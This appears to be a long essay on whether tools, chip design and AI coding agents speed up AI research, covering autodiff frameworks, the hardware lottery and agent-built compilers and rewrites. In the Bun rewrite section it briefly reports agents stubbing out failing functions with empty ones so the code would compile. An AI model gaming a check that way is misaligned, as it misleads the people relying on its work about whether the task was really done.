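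Both calculations are correct, but they answer different questions. A buyer may care about how much density was added. For progress to speed up by itself, each doubling has to take less time without more researchers, and Bloom and his co-authors made the calculation relevant to that. The blog Nintil describes their approach as accepting that progress continued as usual and asking what it cost. That cost is uncertain because chip firms also spend research money on things other than density, such as new kinds of products.

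The 300-fold gain and the 18-fold loss are also compatible, because they measure different things. Gartner/Dataquest estimated how many gates a designer could lay out in a year. Bloom and colleagues counted the people needed to fit more transistors on a chip, many of whom work on light sources, chemicals and factory machines. Design software can't do most of that work. These people had far better computers than their predecessors in the 1970s, but it still took many more of them to keep up the same pace. So computers didn't help them enough to offset the growing difficulty of the problem, which suggests a k below 1 in the terms used for compilers.

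### Using computers and running on them

The novelist Ramez Naam cited chip makers as evidence against a runaway rise in AI. In two guest blog posts in 2014, he argued that a company like Intel already combines thousands of engineers with powerful computers, so it can do far more than any one person. It uses its processors to design better ones, and this has not led to runaway improvement.

Naam also argued that the difficulty of designing a mind grows faster than the mind's intelligence. In a passage that the essayist Gwern quotes, Naam supposed that the difficulty rises with the square of the intelligence. Under that assumption, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

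That result depends on an inconsistency. The square root of 2 is about 1.41, or 70 per cent of 2, so Naam assumed that a designer of intelligence 1 can produce only a mind of intelligence 1. But in his example, a team of intelligence 1 had produced an AI of intelligence 2. If a designer of intelligence x can instead produce 2√x, the successors reach 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, approaching 4. Each is better than the last, but the gains shrink towards zero, so a weaker form of his conclusion still holds. Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, compared the question to estimating the number of alien civilisations, where the answer depends on several probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

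In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) answered the argument from chip makers six years before Naam made it. He compared chip makers to someone who buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays each year. The bond raises this person's income once. If the investor instead put 80 per cent of the interest into more bonds at 5 per cent, the holdings would grow by 4 per cent a year, and an unexpected gift would permanently raise the investor's income. Yudkowsky proposed a similar test for chip design, in which engineers are given better or worse computers to see how much their progress changes.

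He guessed that if Intel's engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, the next doubling might take nineteen months instead of eighteen. With computers from ten years in the future, it might take seventeen. He thought computers were not holding the engineers back, because Intel probably spent little on them compared with salaries and factories.

Then he imagined that the engineers were themselves programs running on the chips they designed, along with the rest of the economy. Let y be the time that passes for them and t the time in the outside world. Yudkowsky assumed that chip speed grows exponentially with the time spent on research, so in suitable units it is e^y. For human engineers, y and t are the same. For engineers who run on the chips, time passes at the speed of the chips, so

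dy/dt = e^y.

Dividing by e^y and integrating gives e^(−y) = C − t, where C is a constant, and therefore

y = −ln(C − t).

This becomes infinite when t reaches C. In a simpler version with sudden jumps in speed, the first doubling takes 18 months, the second 9, and the third 4.5, and all the doublings together take no more than 36 months. If someone gave these engineers chips from six doublings ahead, they would work 64 times as fast. Yudkowsky knew physical limits would stop this, and he didn't expect any of it to happen. He wanted to show how different this scenario is from engineers having computers on their desks.

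One reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern processor on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky answered that Intel could afford to link many old machines together, though he conceded that simulating the physics of new kinds of transistors might be harder. Another reader thought the real bottleneck was getting smaller circuits to work reliably, which supports Yudkowsky's view that faster desktop computers would not have helped much.

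The roadmap's estimates suggest that he underrated the tools. By its figures, designers produced 15 times as many gates a year in 2008 as in 1998. Much of that gain came from reusable blocks and better programs, so taking away only the designers' newer computers would not undo all of it, but many of those programs need fast machines. So in his test, losing ten years of computing power could hurt designers badly, while gaining ten years' worth might help them little, because they would still have to decide what to build and get a factory to make it.

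Hanson objected that the model left out things that even the simplest growth models include. The finding by Bloom and colleagues that Moore's law held while the number of researchers grew by about 7 per cent a year shows how much this can matter. A fixed group of researchers running on faster chips would therefore probably not sustain Moore's law, even measured in their own time. They would get through years of research quickly, but each of those years would bring less progress than the one before.

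### AI as a chip designer

Computers now do some of the chip designers' work, which moves the industry a little closer to Yudkowsky's imaginary case. Intel says its engineers built an AI tool that helps them decide where to put the sensors on a laptop chip. An answer that used to take six weeks now takes minutes. If the engineers have to wait for that answer once in a year-long design project, the tool makes the whole project about 1.13 times as fast.

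In 2022 Nvidia reported a more direct case of AI improving the hardware it runs on. A program trained by trial and reward had designed adding circuits up to 25 per cent smaller than those from standard tools, and nearly 13,000 copies of AI-designed circuits went into Nvidia's next generation of AI processors. In 2025 Google DeepMind said that AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and test changes to code, had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips. Both companies were describing their own work, and the improvements were to small parts of a chip.

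The best-known attempt at a larger part is also the most disputed. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that a program, later named AlphaChip, could arrange a chip's large blocks in under six hours. They said its layouts matched or beat those of human experts in power use, speed and area. Google has since used AlphaChip in designing several generations of the chips it uses to train its AI models.

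Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt Google's method and reported in 2023 that a commercial tool and a much older technique, simulated annealing, generally did better. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and accepts some bad ones early on to avoid getting stuck. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher working for the toolmaker Synopsys, accused the Google team of leaving out details and making unfair comparisons. The Google researchers replied that Kahng's group had not first trained the program on other chips and had used far less computing power. *Nature* reviewed Google's paper and let it stand, with an addendum.

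Kahng's objection is hard to dismiss, because a new method has to beat the best existing program, not only human designers. The Google researchers are right, though, that a program that learns from earlier chips should be tested after doing so. Google's use of the layouts shows that they are good enough for real products, but not how much better they are than a rival program's would have been. Outsiders can't check, because Google keeps those chip designs secret.

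Sellers of design tools expect much more from AI. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Chasing The Next Level Of Productivity*, Cadence chief executive Anirudh Devgan credits transistor-level design, standard cells and reuse with about a tenfold gain each, and AI-based tools with about a hundredfold gain. Cadence sells such tools, and the article's summary of his talk gives no measurements to support the hundredfold figure.

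Even if he is right, the total time to produce a chip would fall much less. The 2001 roadmap measured design and checking in months or years, and manufacture in weeks. If a chip takes 52 weeks to design and 12 to make, designing it a hundred times as fast would cut the total from 64 weeks to about 12.5, making the whole process roughly five times as fast. A further hundredfold improvement in design would save only half a week.

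## Did shared software tools speed up AI research?

Faster chips help AI researchers only if the researchers can write programs that use them, and for a long time many did the hardest part of that work by hand. To train a neural network, a program has to calculate how much the error would change if it adjusted each weight slightly. These rates of change are called derivatives, and together they make up the gradient.

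*Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers used to train new models. They derived the model's derivatives on paper, wrote code for the formulas, and plugged that code into a standard program for adjusting the weights. This was slow and prone to mistakes. A wrong sign might make the network learn badly without crashing the program. Frameworks such as PyTorch now compute the derivatives for the researcher, using a method called reverse-mode automatic differentiation.

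### How a framework calculates a gradient

Suppose a tiny model has two adjustable numbers, w and b. Its input is 3 and the right answer is 10. It makes a prediction, u, and then calculates the error, E:

u = 3w + b

E = (u − 10)²

If w = 2 and b = 1, the prediction is 7 and the error is 9. The framework records both steps as it runs them, then works backwards through the record.

1. The derivative of (u − 10)² with respect to u is 2(u − 10), which is −6 here. Raising u slightly would therefore lower the error by about six times as much.
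2. When w rises, u rises three times as much, so the derivative of the error with respect to w is −6 × 3 = −18. When b rises, u rises by the same amount, so the derivative for b is −6 × 1 = −6.

Both derivatives are negative, so the program should raise both numbers. If it raises each by a hundredth of its derivative's size, w becomes 2.18 and b becomes 1.06. The prediction is then 7.6, and the error falls from 9 to 5.76. Training repeats this many times on many examples.

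A deep learning framework's developers write the derivative of each basic operation once. The framework can then combine these derivatives for any program built from those operations, including one with loops and branches, so a researcher who adds a layer to a network doesn't have to work out any derivatives by hand.

A programmer could also estimate the gradient by changing each weight a little and rerunning the network, but a network with a million weights would need about a million runs to adjust the weights once. Reverse mode needs one run forwards and one backwards, however many weights there are. According to Baydin and colleagues, it takes less than six times as many operations as the original calculation, and typically two to three times as many. They also timed the methods on a formula from physical chemistry. The table shows how long each method took to calculate the gradient, as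 a multiple of the time needed to calculate the formula once.

| Method | 1 variable | 8 variables | 22 variables | 50 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing each variable in turn | 1.1 | 6.9 | 17.2 | 28.6 |
| Forward mode (one pass per variable) | 1.3 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| Reverse mode | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

The disadvantage of reverse mode is that it uses more memory, because the program has to keep its intermediate results for the trip back.

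Automatic differentiation was already old when most AI researchers took it up. Bert Speelpenning wrote a program in 1980 that applied it automatically to other programs, and Léon Bottou and Yann LeCun included it in SN, a system for neural networks, in 1988. Even so, Baydin and Pearlmutter wrote in *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning* (2014) that people in machine learning and several other fields made "scant use of available tools". Specialists in automatic differentiation and those in machine learning hardly knew of each other's work and sometimes rediscovered it.

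Researchers could manage without automatic differentiation tools partly because they had backpropagation, the special case of reverse-mode automatic differentiation for neural networks, which became famous in 1986. Someone using a standard network could copy the known formulas, so the new tools probably saved the most work for people trying something unusual.

### From CUDA to Triton

The next obstacle was programming the chip. Graphics processing units (GPUs) draw images by doing many simple calculations at once, which also suits matrix multiplication. But early users had to express their calculations as graphics operations, with tables of numbers stored as images. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which let them program its GPUs in a version of C, though they still had to write their own kernels, the functions that run on the GPU.

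Theano, which a group at the University of Montreal began developing in 2008, automated the calculus and much of the GPU programming. As Al-Rfou, Alain and colleagues (2016) explain in *Theano*, a user writes a formula in Python, and Theano derives the gradient, simplifies the calculation and generates fast code. The user can switch the same program between an ordinary processor and a GPU by changing one setting. About 250 people contributed to Theano, and other programmers built simpler tools on top of it, including Keras. Theano's developers stopped work in 2017, according to *Unveiling the frontiers of deep learning* (2023), so researchers with Theano code had to move it to another framework or do without updates.

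Researchers also spent a lot of time rebuilding one another's work. Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Caffe* that reproducing a published result could take a researcher or engineer months. Their framework, developed at Berkeley, let users describe a network in a text file, separately from the code that ran it. They also published trained networks, with the code and settings used to train them, so other labs could adapt the networks to new tasks. Later libraries, such as Hugging Face's Transformers, let users download a trained language model and run it with a few lines of code.

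Each framework still came with its own kernels, which its developers had to retune for each new type of chip. Nvidia's cuDNN library took over this tuning. *cuDNN* (Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues, 2014) reports that adding the library to Caffe made a standard network run 36 per cent faster and use less memory. The library ran at 0.8 to 2.25 times the speed of cuda-convnet2, a specialist's hand-written kernels, so an expert could still beat it in some cases. But its users could benefit from Nvidia's later work without tuning anything themselves. *TensorFlow* (Abadi, Barham and colleagues, 2016) cites a later version of cuDNN that ran several popular image models two to four times as fast as an earlier one.

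TensorFlow was Google's replacement for DistBelief, an earlier system that trained large networks across many machines. DistBelief users had to modify its central C++ code to try a new rule for adjusting the weights, though most were used to simpler languages such as Python. TensorFlow let them write such rules without changing that code, and more than 60 teams at Google used it within about a year.

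With Theano and TensorFlow, users first described the whole calculation and then handed it to the framework to run, which made mistakes hard to trace. PyTorch runs each line immediately, like any other Python program, so a user can print a value halfway through. In *PyTorch* (2019), Paszke, Lerer and colleagues write that they would give up 10 per cent of the speed for a much simpler tool. They show a small image-classifying network in 20 lines of code, ten of which only rebuild a layer that PyTorch already includes. The code contains no derivatives because PyTorch calculates them automatically.

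Those 20 lines also contain a bug. The program applies a function to the output of its first layer and stores the result, but then passes on the original output. PyTorch calculates derivatives for the program as written, so it would not catch this. In Brooks's terms, the framework removes accidental work, but the researcher still has to decide what the network should do and check that the program does it.

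Triton, which OpenAI released in 2021, made it easier to write new kernels. A programmer uses a Python-based language to specify what should happen to each tile of a table, and Triton's compiler arranges the parallel threads and fast memory within the tile.

It is easier to count the users of these tools than to measure how much time the tools saved. Paszke and colleagues counted 296 papers that mentioned PyTorch among the submissions to ICLR 2019, a major AI conference. Futurum Group's *With the Rise of PyTorch TensorFlow's Deep Learning Dominance May Be Waning* reports that OpenAI standardised on PyTorch so its developers could create and share models faster, but that is a reason for choosing the tool, not a measured result. Measuring the time saved the way Prechelt compared programming languages would require asking many people to build the same new network with and without a framework.

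### Drexler's network of tools

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* that automatic differentiation turned neural networks from a specialised practice into a "broadly accessible discipline". Theano and its successors derived gradients automatically, and he says the resulting change, together with huge datasets and GPUs, set off the deep-learning revolution.

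Drexler uses this as an example of how AI progress leads to further progress. He describes a large collection of specialised tools that each speed up some part of research, rather than the single machine people have often imagined rewriting itself until it becomes superintelligent. For instance, one program searches for good training settings and may need far fewer trial runs than trying every combination would. Another looks for better network designs, and others generate kernels. Some of these tools are AI systems themselves, so the research they speed up also improves them, but no single system carries out the whole process.

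His account fits the history of frameworks better than the image of a self-rewriting machine does, because no framework designed its own successor. Theano's developers borrowed the style of an existing Python library for handling tables, and PyTorch's developers took ideas from several earlier frameworks and used Nvidia's kernels.

His claim about access is also plausible, since a student who could write Python no longer had to be good at both calculus and GPU programming. But the first big success did not depend on these tools. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and two colleagues won a major image-recognition contest with AlexNet, a network they trained on two GPUs using code Krizhevsky wrote himself. Frameworks later made such networks much easier for others to use and modify, so they probably did more to spread the breakthrough than to cause it.

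For many years, AI progress led to better software tools almost entirely through people. Better frameworks helped researchers build better image classifiers and translation systems, but those systems couldn't help write the next framework. Their success attracted money and programmers, and some of those programmers improved the tools. If tools sped up AI mainly by bringing more people into it, the acceleration would not be self-sustaining, because researchers are an outside input. AI systems that write kernels link AI progress to better tools more directly.

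Drexler expects the remaining research tasks to be automated eventually and considers only the timing uncertain. He accepts that removing one bottleneck brings only a modest gain and that a revolution would require removing all of them, which is close to Amdahl's argument. The history of frameworks can't establish that the remaining tasks will be automated. Frameworks automated the derivation of gradients, a well-defined task with one right answer that people had known how to automate for decades. Choosing a worthwhile research question is much harder to define.

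### Easy to write but slow to run

Shared tools may also slow down researchers whose ideas don't fit them. In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), Paul Barham and Michael Isard, who had both helped write TensorFlow, argue that the people who build machine learning systems are getting very good at speeding up five-year-old models while gradually making new ideas harder to explore.

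They ran into this problem while working on capsule networks, which are designed to recognise images. A capsule is a group of artificial neurons that represents a feature of the image, including properties such as its position, and the network compares the outputs of different capsules to identify what the image shows. This needs an unusual calculation for which the standard libraries had no kernel. Colyer's (2019) summary, also called *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut*, describes what happened when they tried to run it.

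Their code was reasonably efficient on an ordinary processor, but on GPUs and Google's own AI chips, good performance depended on a small set of hand-tuned kernels. Barham and Isard tried tools that generate new kernels automatically, but these handled only small pieces of code and often produced slow results. For a conventional image operation, one tool's kernel was still eight times slower after an hour of searching. For the capsule calculation, a tool called Tensor Comprehensions beat a hand-tuned kernel after about 17 minutes, but a full model may need many kernels.

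The best solution they found in both TensorFlow and PyTorch was to build the calculation out of operations that already had fast kernels. This required copying and rearranging about a hundred times as much data as the calculation needed.

The same dependence makes the programming languages hard to improve. Programmers would find it convenient to label the sides of a table "height" or "colour" instead of remembering their order, but the kernels require a fixed order. A language designer can't easily add labels without new kernels, and the kernels' developers have little reason to support labels that no language uses. In Parnas's terms, the kernels' interface exposes a design decision, the order of the data, that people now want to change.

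PyTorch's developers said that users could easily implement any new network design. This doesn't contradict Barham and Isard, because a design that takes an afternoon to write may still run too slowly to test properly. If it takes ten times as long to train as a standard network, a researcher can try only a tenth as many versions on the same machines.

Better tools can close part of this gap. In *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions* (2018), two Princeton students, Nair and Jiang, used Tensor Comprehensions to generate new kernels for parts of a capsule network and made training 2.2 times as fast. Triton and newer compilers address the same difficulty. But two years after Barham and Isard, Pete Warden, who had also worked on TensorFlow, wrote in *Why are ML Compilers so Hard?* (2021) that many layers were still defined only by their hand-optimised code, so a compiler had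 no simpler description to work from, and that researchers kept inventing new layers.

### The hardware lottery

Barham and Isard describe a problem with one generation of tools. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that it was part of a much older pattern. She says a research idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

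Hooker's main example is neural networks. Most of their basic methods existed by the end of the 1980s, but deep networks did not become widely accepted until much later. Hooker attributes the delay largely to ordinary processors, which run instructions mostly in sequence and fetch data over a slow connection to memory. That makes them bad at multiplying the large matrices neural networks use. Several groups built special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but the chips were expensive and had no shared software or large market. GPUs had a large market because people bought them for video games.

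"The Hardware Lottery", by Sara Hooker, compares two projects that trained a network to recognise cats. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores. A year later, another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Software also made some ideas easier to pursue than others. Until the mid-1990s, AI students usually had to learn LISP or Prolog, languages well suited to programs that reason with logical rules. Neural networks were awkward to write in either language, so most people who studied neural networks used lower-level languages such as C++. Hooker thinks this was one reason rule-based AI stayed popular for so long.

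Hooker's examples show that tools can make an idea practical or impractical, but it's harder to tell how many years the wrong tools delayed progress. Researchers in the 1990s also had slower chips of every kind and far smaller collections of images. And Hooker chose her main example knowing that neural networks eventually worked. Many other ideas were just as poorly suited to the hardware of the time but would have failed on any machine, and these are rarely written about. Hooker admits that it is difficult to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

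She expected the problem to get worse. A new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, so manufacturers preferred to speed up operations that many customers already used. The more they did this for matrix multiplication, the greater the disadvantage for researchers whose ideas didn't rely on it.

Later work has qualified and extended her argument. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also influence hardware, because writing algorithms and software for a coming type of chip before it is widely available helps create a market for it. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) calls the lottery double-edged, because concentrating on methods that fit current machines can speed up progress as well as hold back alternatives. This seems right, and it means a tool could raise the average speed of research while delaying some important discovery.

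Interviews with researchers who work on language provide some direct evidence. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) describes a "software lottery", in which people choose methods partly because common software makes them easy to implement. Some participants remembered using their own group's software or writing new code for every project. Even the strongest opponents of Python's dominance used it for most of their work. These interviews can show that tools influence people's choices, but not whether the neglected methods would have been better.

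An early lead can also reinforce itself. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that once a type of model becomes fashionable, more people tune its settings, which improves its results and makes it look even better. Researchers' choice of tests for comparing models can start this process, as can hardware.

When AI systems carry out research, chance can also affect which ideas they pursue. An automated researcher may have an idea, write one program to test it, and pursue or drop the idea based on the result. *The Implementation Lottery* (2026) compares different programs that implement the same idea. In a typical case, twelve programs scored between 86.25 and 87.5 per cent on the same 160 questions, a difference of only two questions. But an automated researcher choosing between ideas that score about the same could easily pick the one that happened to get the better program.

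### Can anyone separate the tools from the chips, data and ideas?

The people who built the frameworks credited other developments as well as their own work. Abadi and colleagues attributed the success of machine learning to better models, large datasets, and software that made large amounts of computing power easy to use. Paszke and colleagues listed four developments behind deep-learning software: languages that handle whole tables of numbers, automatic differentiation, the free software available for Python, and GPUs with their kernel libraries.

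The contributions of better software tools and better chips are hard to separate because their effects multiply. Suppose better tools double a team's output and better chips raise it tenfold, so that together they raise it from 1 to 20. Without the tools, output would be 10, and without the chips it would be 2. By this measure, the tools account for 10 units of the gain and the chips for 18, which adds up to 28, although the whole gain is only 19.

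Comparing the factors on a logarithmic scale avoids this double counting. It attributes about 23 per cent of the gain to the tools, because log 2 / log 20 is about 0.23. But it also assumes that each factor would have been the same without the other, which is clearly false here. cuDNN is useless without a GPU, and without such software a GPU is useful mainly to the few people who can program it.

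Timing also does little to separate the effect of software tools from other causes. CUDA appeared in 2007, Theano's development began in 2008, and ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used in the 2012 contest, followed in 2009. Over the next ten years, the chips, datasets and frameworks all improved, while companies hired many more researchers and spent more on training. No comparable field got the chips and data but had to keep deriving gradients by hand.

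The clearest before-and-after figures are for running speed, such as the 36 per cent gain from cuDNN. If a faster kernel halves training time, a team can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, but only if waiting for results was limiting its work. Estimates of algorithmic progress mostly miss such gains because they count the calculations that training requires, and a faster kernel may do the same calculations in less time. These estimates also leave out the weeks researchers save by no longer working out derivatives by hand.

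## What can AI systems now build or improve in the software that AI depends on?

People wrote Theano, CUDA and PyTorch, but AI coding agents can now do some of this work. They write, run and correct code over many steps with little human input. A programmer types a request in English and the agent writes the Python or C. This looks like another step up in abstraction, following those from machine code to FORTRAN and then to scripting languages.

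Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, takes roughly this view. In 2023 he called English the hottest new programming language. At the end of 2025 he described agents, with their instructions and tools, as a new layer of abstraction on top of the usual ones, though an unreliable one that is hard to understand.

But an agent lacks two properties that programmers rely on in a compiler. A compiler accepts only programs with a defined meaning, and its output has to do what the program specifies. A request such as "make the login page faster" could mean many things, and nothing guarantees that the agent's code does any of them. The same request may also produce different code tomorrow. Programmers can discard a compiler's output and recompile the source, but they therefore keep and maintain an agent's code, so in that respect an agent is more like a programmer who builds layers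 than like a layer.

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra objected to programming in natural language in a late-1970s note, *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*. He argued that formal notation helps people rather than being a burden machines impose on them. A formal text has to obey only a few simple rules, and those rules exclude a lot of nonsense that people can hardly avoid in ordinary language. A looser interface might therefore make more work for both people and machines. He suspected that machines programmed in Dutch or English would be as hard to use as to build.

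They were certainly hard to build. Whether they are hard to use depends on what supplies any precision missing from the request. In two large projects from 2026, older software supplied most of it.

### A C compiler written by 16 agents

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes an experiment from February 2026. He had 16 copies of the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model write a C compiler in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. They worked for two weeks without internet access and produced about 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000.

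The compiler can build Linux 6.9 for three processor families. It also compiles the databases SQLite and PostgreSQL and the game Doom. It passes 99 per cent of the tests in most of the standard compiler test suites Carlini tried.

No agent was in charge. To claim a task, an agent put a file with the task's name in a shared folder. When it finished, it merged its changes with the other agents' and deleted the file, and a new session began. This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. Linux was harder because it was one huge job. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes.

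Carlini solved this with GCC, the existing compiler at the top of the bootstrapping ladder described earlier.

1. A test program compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC, and the rest with the new compiler.
2. If the resulting Linux worked, the new compiler had handled its share of the files correctly.
3. If it failed, the test program recompiled some of those files with GCC to narrow down where the fault was.

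Each agent could then look for different bugs in different files.

The new compiler is not a replacement for GCC. Even with all its optimisations on, it produces less efficient code than GCC does with none. If optimisation speeds up programs by roughly the factor of 3.3 that Scott measured for whole-number programs, ordinary software built with the new compiler would run at less than a third of its usual speed. The agents also failed to write a usable version of a part needed to start Linux on PC processors. Their version produced over 60 kilobytes of code where Linux allows 32, so the compiler relies on GCC for that step. Carlini tried hard to fix several such faults, but new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked.

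At Corbató's 1,200 lines a year, one person would need 83 years to write 100,000 lines. That comparison overstates the agents' productivity, because they often reimplemented features the compiler already had, and Carlini assigned one of them to merge the duplicates. The change from one model to the next is better evidence of progress. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any big project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux.

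Chris Lattner, who started the LLVM compiler project, reviewed the code. According to a summary by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Lattner was generally impressed and concluded that AI automates the implementation of software, which makes design and long-term care of the code more important. The project did not improve the toolchain, since GCC is better and free. Carlini meant it to test the limits of what the models could do.

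### Translating Bun in 11 days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project whose result people use. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version himself in Zig, a language where programmers must release memory by hand. If they forget, the program gradually uses up memory, and if they release the same memory twice, it may crash. Bun had many such bugs, and Rust's compiler rejects most code that contains them.

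In May 2026, Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, into Rust in 11 days. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

1. He spent about three hours with Claude working out how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. Agents then went through every data field to determine when the program could safely release its memory.
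2. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448. One agent wrote each translation, two others looked for mistakes in it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and another applied the corrections.
3. None of the code worked yet. The Rust compiler found about 16,000 errors, which 64 agents divided among themselves.
4. The agents ran Bun's existing tests and fixed the failures until every test passed on every type of computer that Bun supports.

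Sumner watched for problems throughout and changed the instructions when he found one. For instance, when he told the agents to get the code to compile, they replaced some of the failing functions with empty ones. He then told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

The tests made about 1.4 million checks on Linux. They were usable because they are written in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, and don't depend on the language Bun is written in. They still missed some errors, and Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed. One came from a line that added a file to a list and checked the result. In Zig, the line always ran. The Rust version looked almost the same, but Rust leaves out lines with that kind of check in released software, so the file was never added.

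The new version fixes 128 bugs and runs 2 to 5 per cent faster in Sumner's tests. After 2,000 consecutive builds of the same project, the old version used 6,745 megabytes of memory and the new one used 609. Some of this improvement came from work done after the translation.

Sumner estimates that the job would have taken three engineers a year, about 33 times as long as it took. The saving in money was smaller, since the models cost around $165,000, about a fifth of the $900,000 that three engineers would have cost at an assumed $300,000 each. Nobody has tested his estimate, and he says he would never have spent a year on this, so the realistic alternative was to keep the old code and keep fixing bugs.

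Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on Bun. In July, Willison (2026) found a Bun version number in his copy of Claude Code that was not yet on general release, which supports Sumner's claim that Claude Code had moved to the Rust version. An AI system had therefore rewritten part of the software it runs on. The effect on the next project is tiny, though. Claude Code now typically starts in 464 milliseconds on Linux instead of 517, which makes almost no difference to an agent that works for hours.

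In both projects, people had already settled what the software should do. The C language has a published standard, GCC and its test suites reflect decades of decisions about how to apply it, and the Zig version of Bun specified exactly what the Rust version had to do. In Brooks's terms, most of the essential work was finished. Carlini says that most of his effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, and that without a nearly perfect check Claude would solve the wrong problem. This supports Dijkstra, because people could give the instructions in English but needed something more exact to judge the result.

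The same condition limits what other teams can learn from these two projects, because a team that wants a new kind of program has no existing equivalent, such as GCC, to compare it with.

### Faster kernels and training code

Improvements to training software are simpler to check, since anyone can time it. An agent can change the code, confirm that the results are still right, and keep the change if the program runs faster.

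Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which also helped with chip design, works this way. It uses the best versions of a program as starting points for more changes. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) cites two results from 2025. AlphaEvolve sped up an important kernel used to train Google's Gemini models by 23 per cent, and it found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing power.

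AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models, so this is another feedback loop, but making one kernel faster speeds up training as a whole by less. If the kernel took up 5 per cent of training time (an invented figure), making it 23 per cent faster would shorten training by about 0.9 per cent. The better scheduling is a one-time gain, like getting 0.7 per cent more machines.

Other systems have beaten human experts at similar jobs. In January 2026 TTT-Discover, which keeps training a model while it works on a single problem, improved a kernel for the protein-structure program AlphaFold by more than 15 per cent over the best human version. The engineers who set the problem said its strategy was similar to that of the best people but better executed. In March, Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on improving the training code of a small language model. It tried around 700 changes and found about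 20 that helped, which together cut the training time by about 11 per cent. Karpathy had not found these changes himself, but he did not consider them groundbreaking research.

Much larger speedups usually come from starting with slow code. Cunningham and Shetty mention a program that an AI system made 142 times as fast by replacing plain Python with calls to a standard mathematical library, the same remedy as for the slow matrix multiplication described earlier.

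Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor and asks it to make the code faster. Anthropic reports an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. The later speed-up was about 17 times as large, but the gains did not build on each other, because each model started from the original code. The test also doesn't show that training a leading model became 52 times as fast, since specialists have already heavily tuned the code used to train leading models.

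### An agent that edits its own program

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, builds on its own earlier results. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical machine, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible for real software, so Zhang and colleagues used tests instead.

The system starts with a simple coding agent, a program that sends requests to a language model and lets the model edit files and run commands. In each round, the system chooses an agent from its archive, and that agent changes its own code. The system then tests the new version on a set of programming problems and adds it to the archive if it still works. It keeps weaker versions too, because they may later lead to better ones.

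After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on a sample of problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The changes included better tools for viewing and editing files, and a step in which the agent writes several solutions and picks one.

This is real progress over Lenat's EURISKO, which introduced bugs whenever it changed its control code. There is also some evidence that improvements helped to produce further ones. Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, and that version improved less, so k, in the terms used for compilers, was above zero.

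However, it could have been far from 1. The gain on SWE-bench averages less than half a percentage point per round, and the system never changed the language model. It could only get better results from that model until a person supplied a new one.

In September 2026, researchers in China posted a preprint that suggests a scale for such systems. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, the scale has five levels, and people still do most of the directing at the lower ones. Zhang and colleagues chose the goal, the tests and the language model, so their system still depended heavily on people.

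### The NanoGPT records

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Its long record of human effort lets researchers measure how much agents add to work that people have already done well. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, classified the contest's first 77 records. From May 2024 to March 2026, those records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

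Some records came from deep ideas. One introduced Muon, a new rule for adjusting a network's weights that developers of much larger models later adopted. But the shallow and moderate ideas, such as switching to a newly released library, together gave a factor of about 21.

Four of the 77 records are credited jointly to an AI agent and a person, and METR rated none of the four as deep. One agent sped up training by about 1.2 per cent, mainly by replacing slow Python loops with library calls. Another found that the compiled code ignored one of the program's settings, a leaky abstraction that people had missed for months. METR found these records similar to a random sample of recent human ones, though four are too few for a firm conclusion. Nobody has published how many failed attempts preceded them, or how much people directed the agents.

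### The apple-picking model

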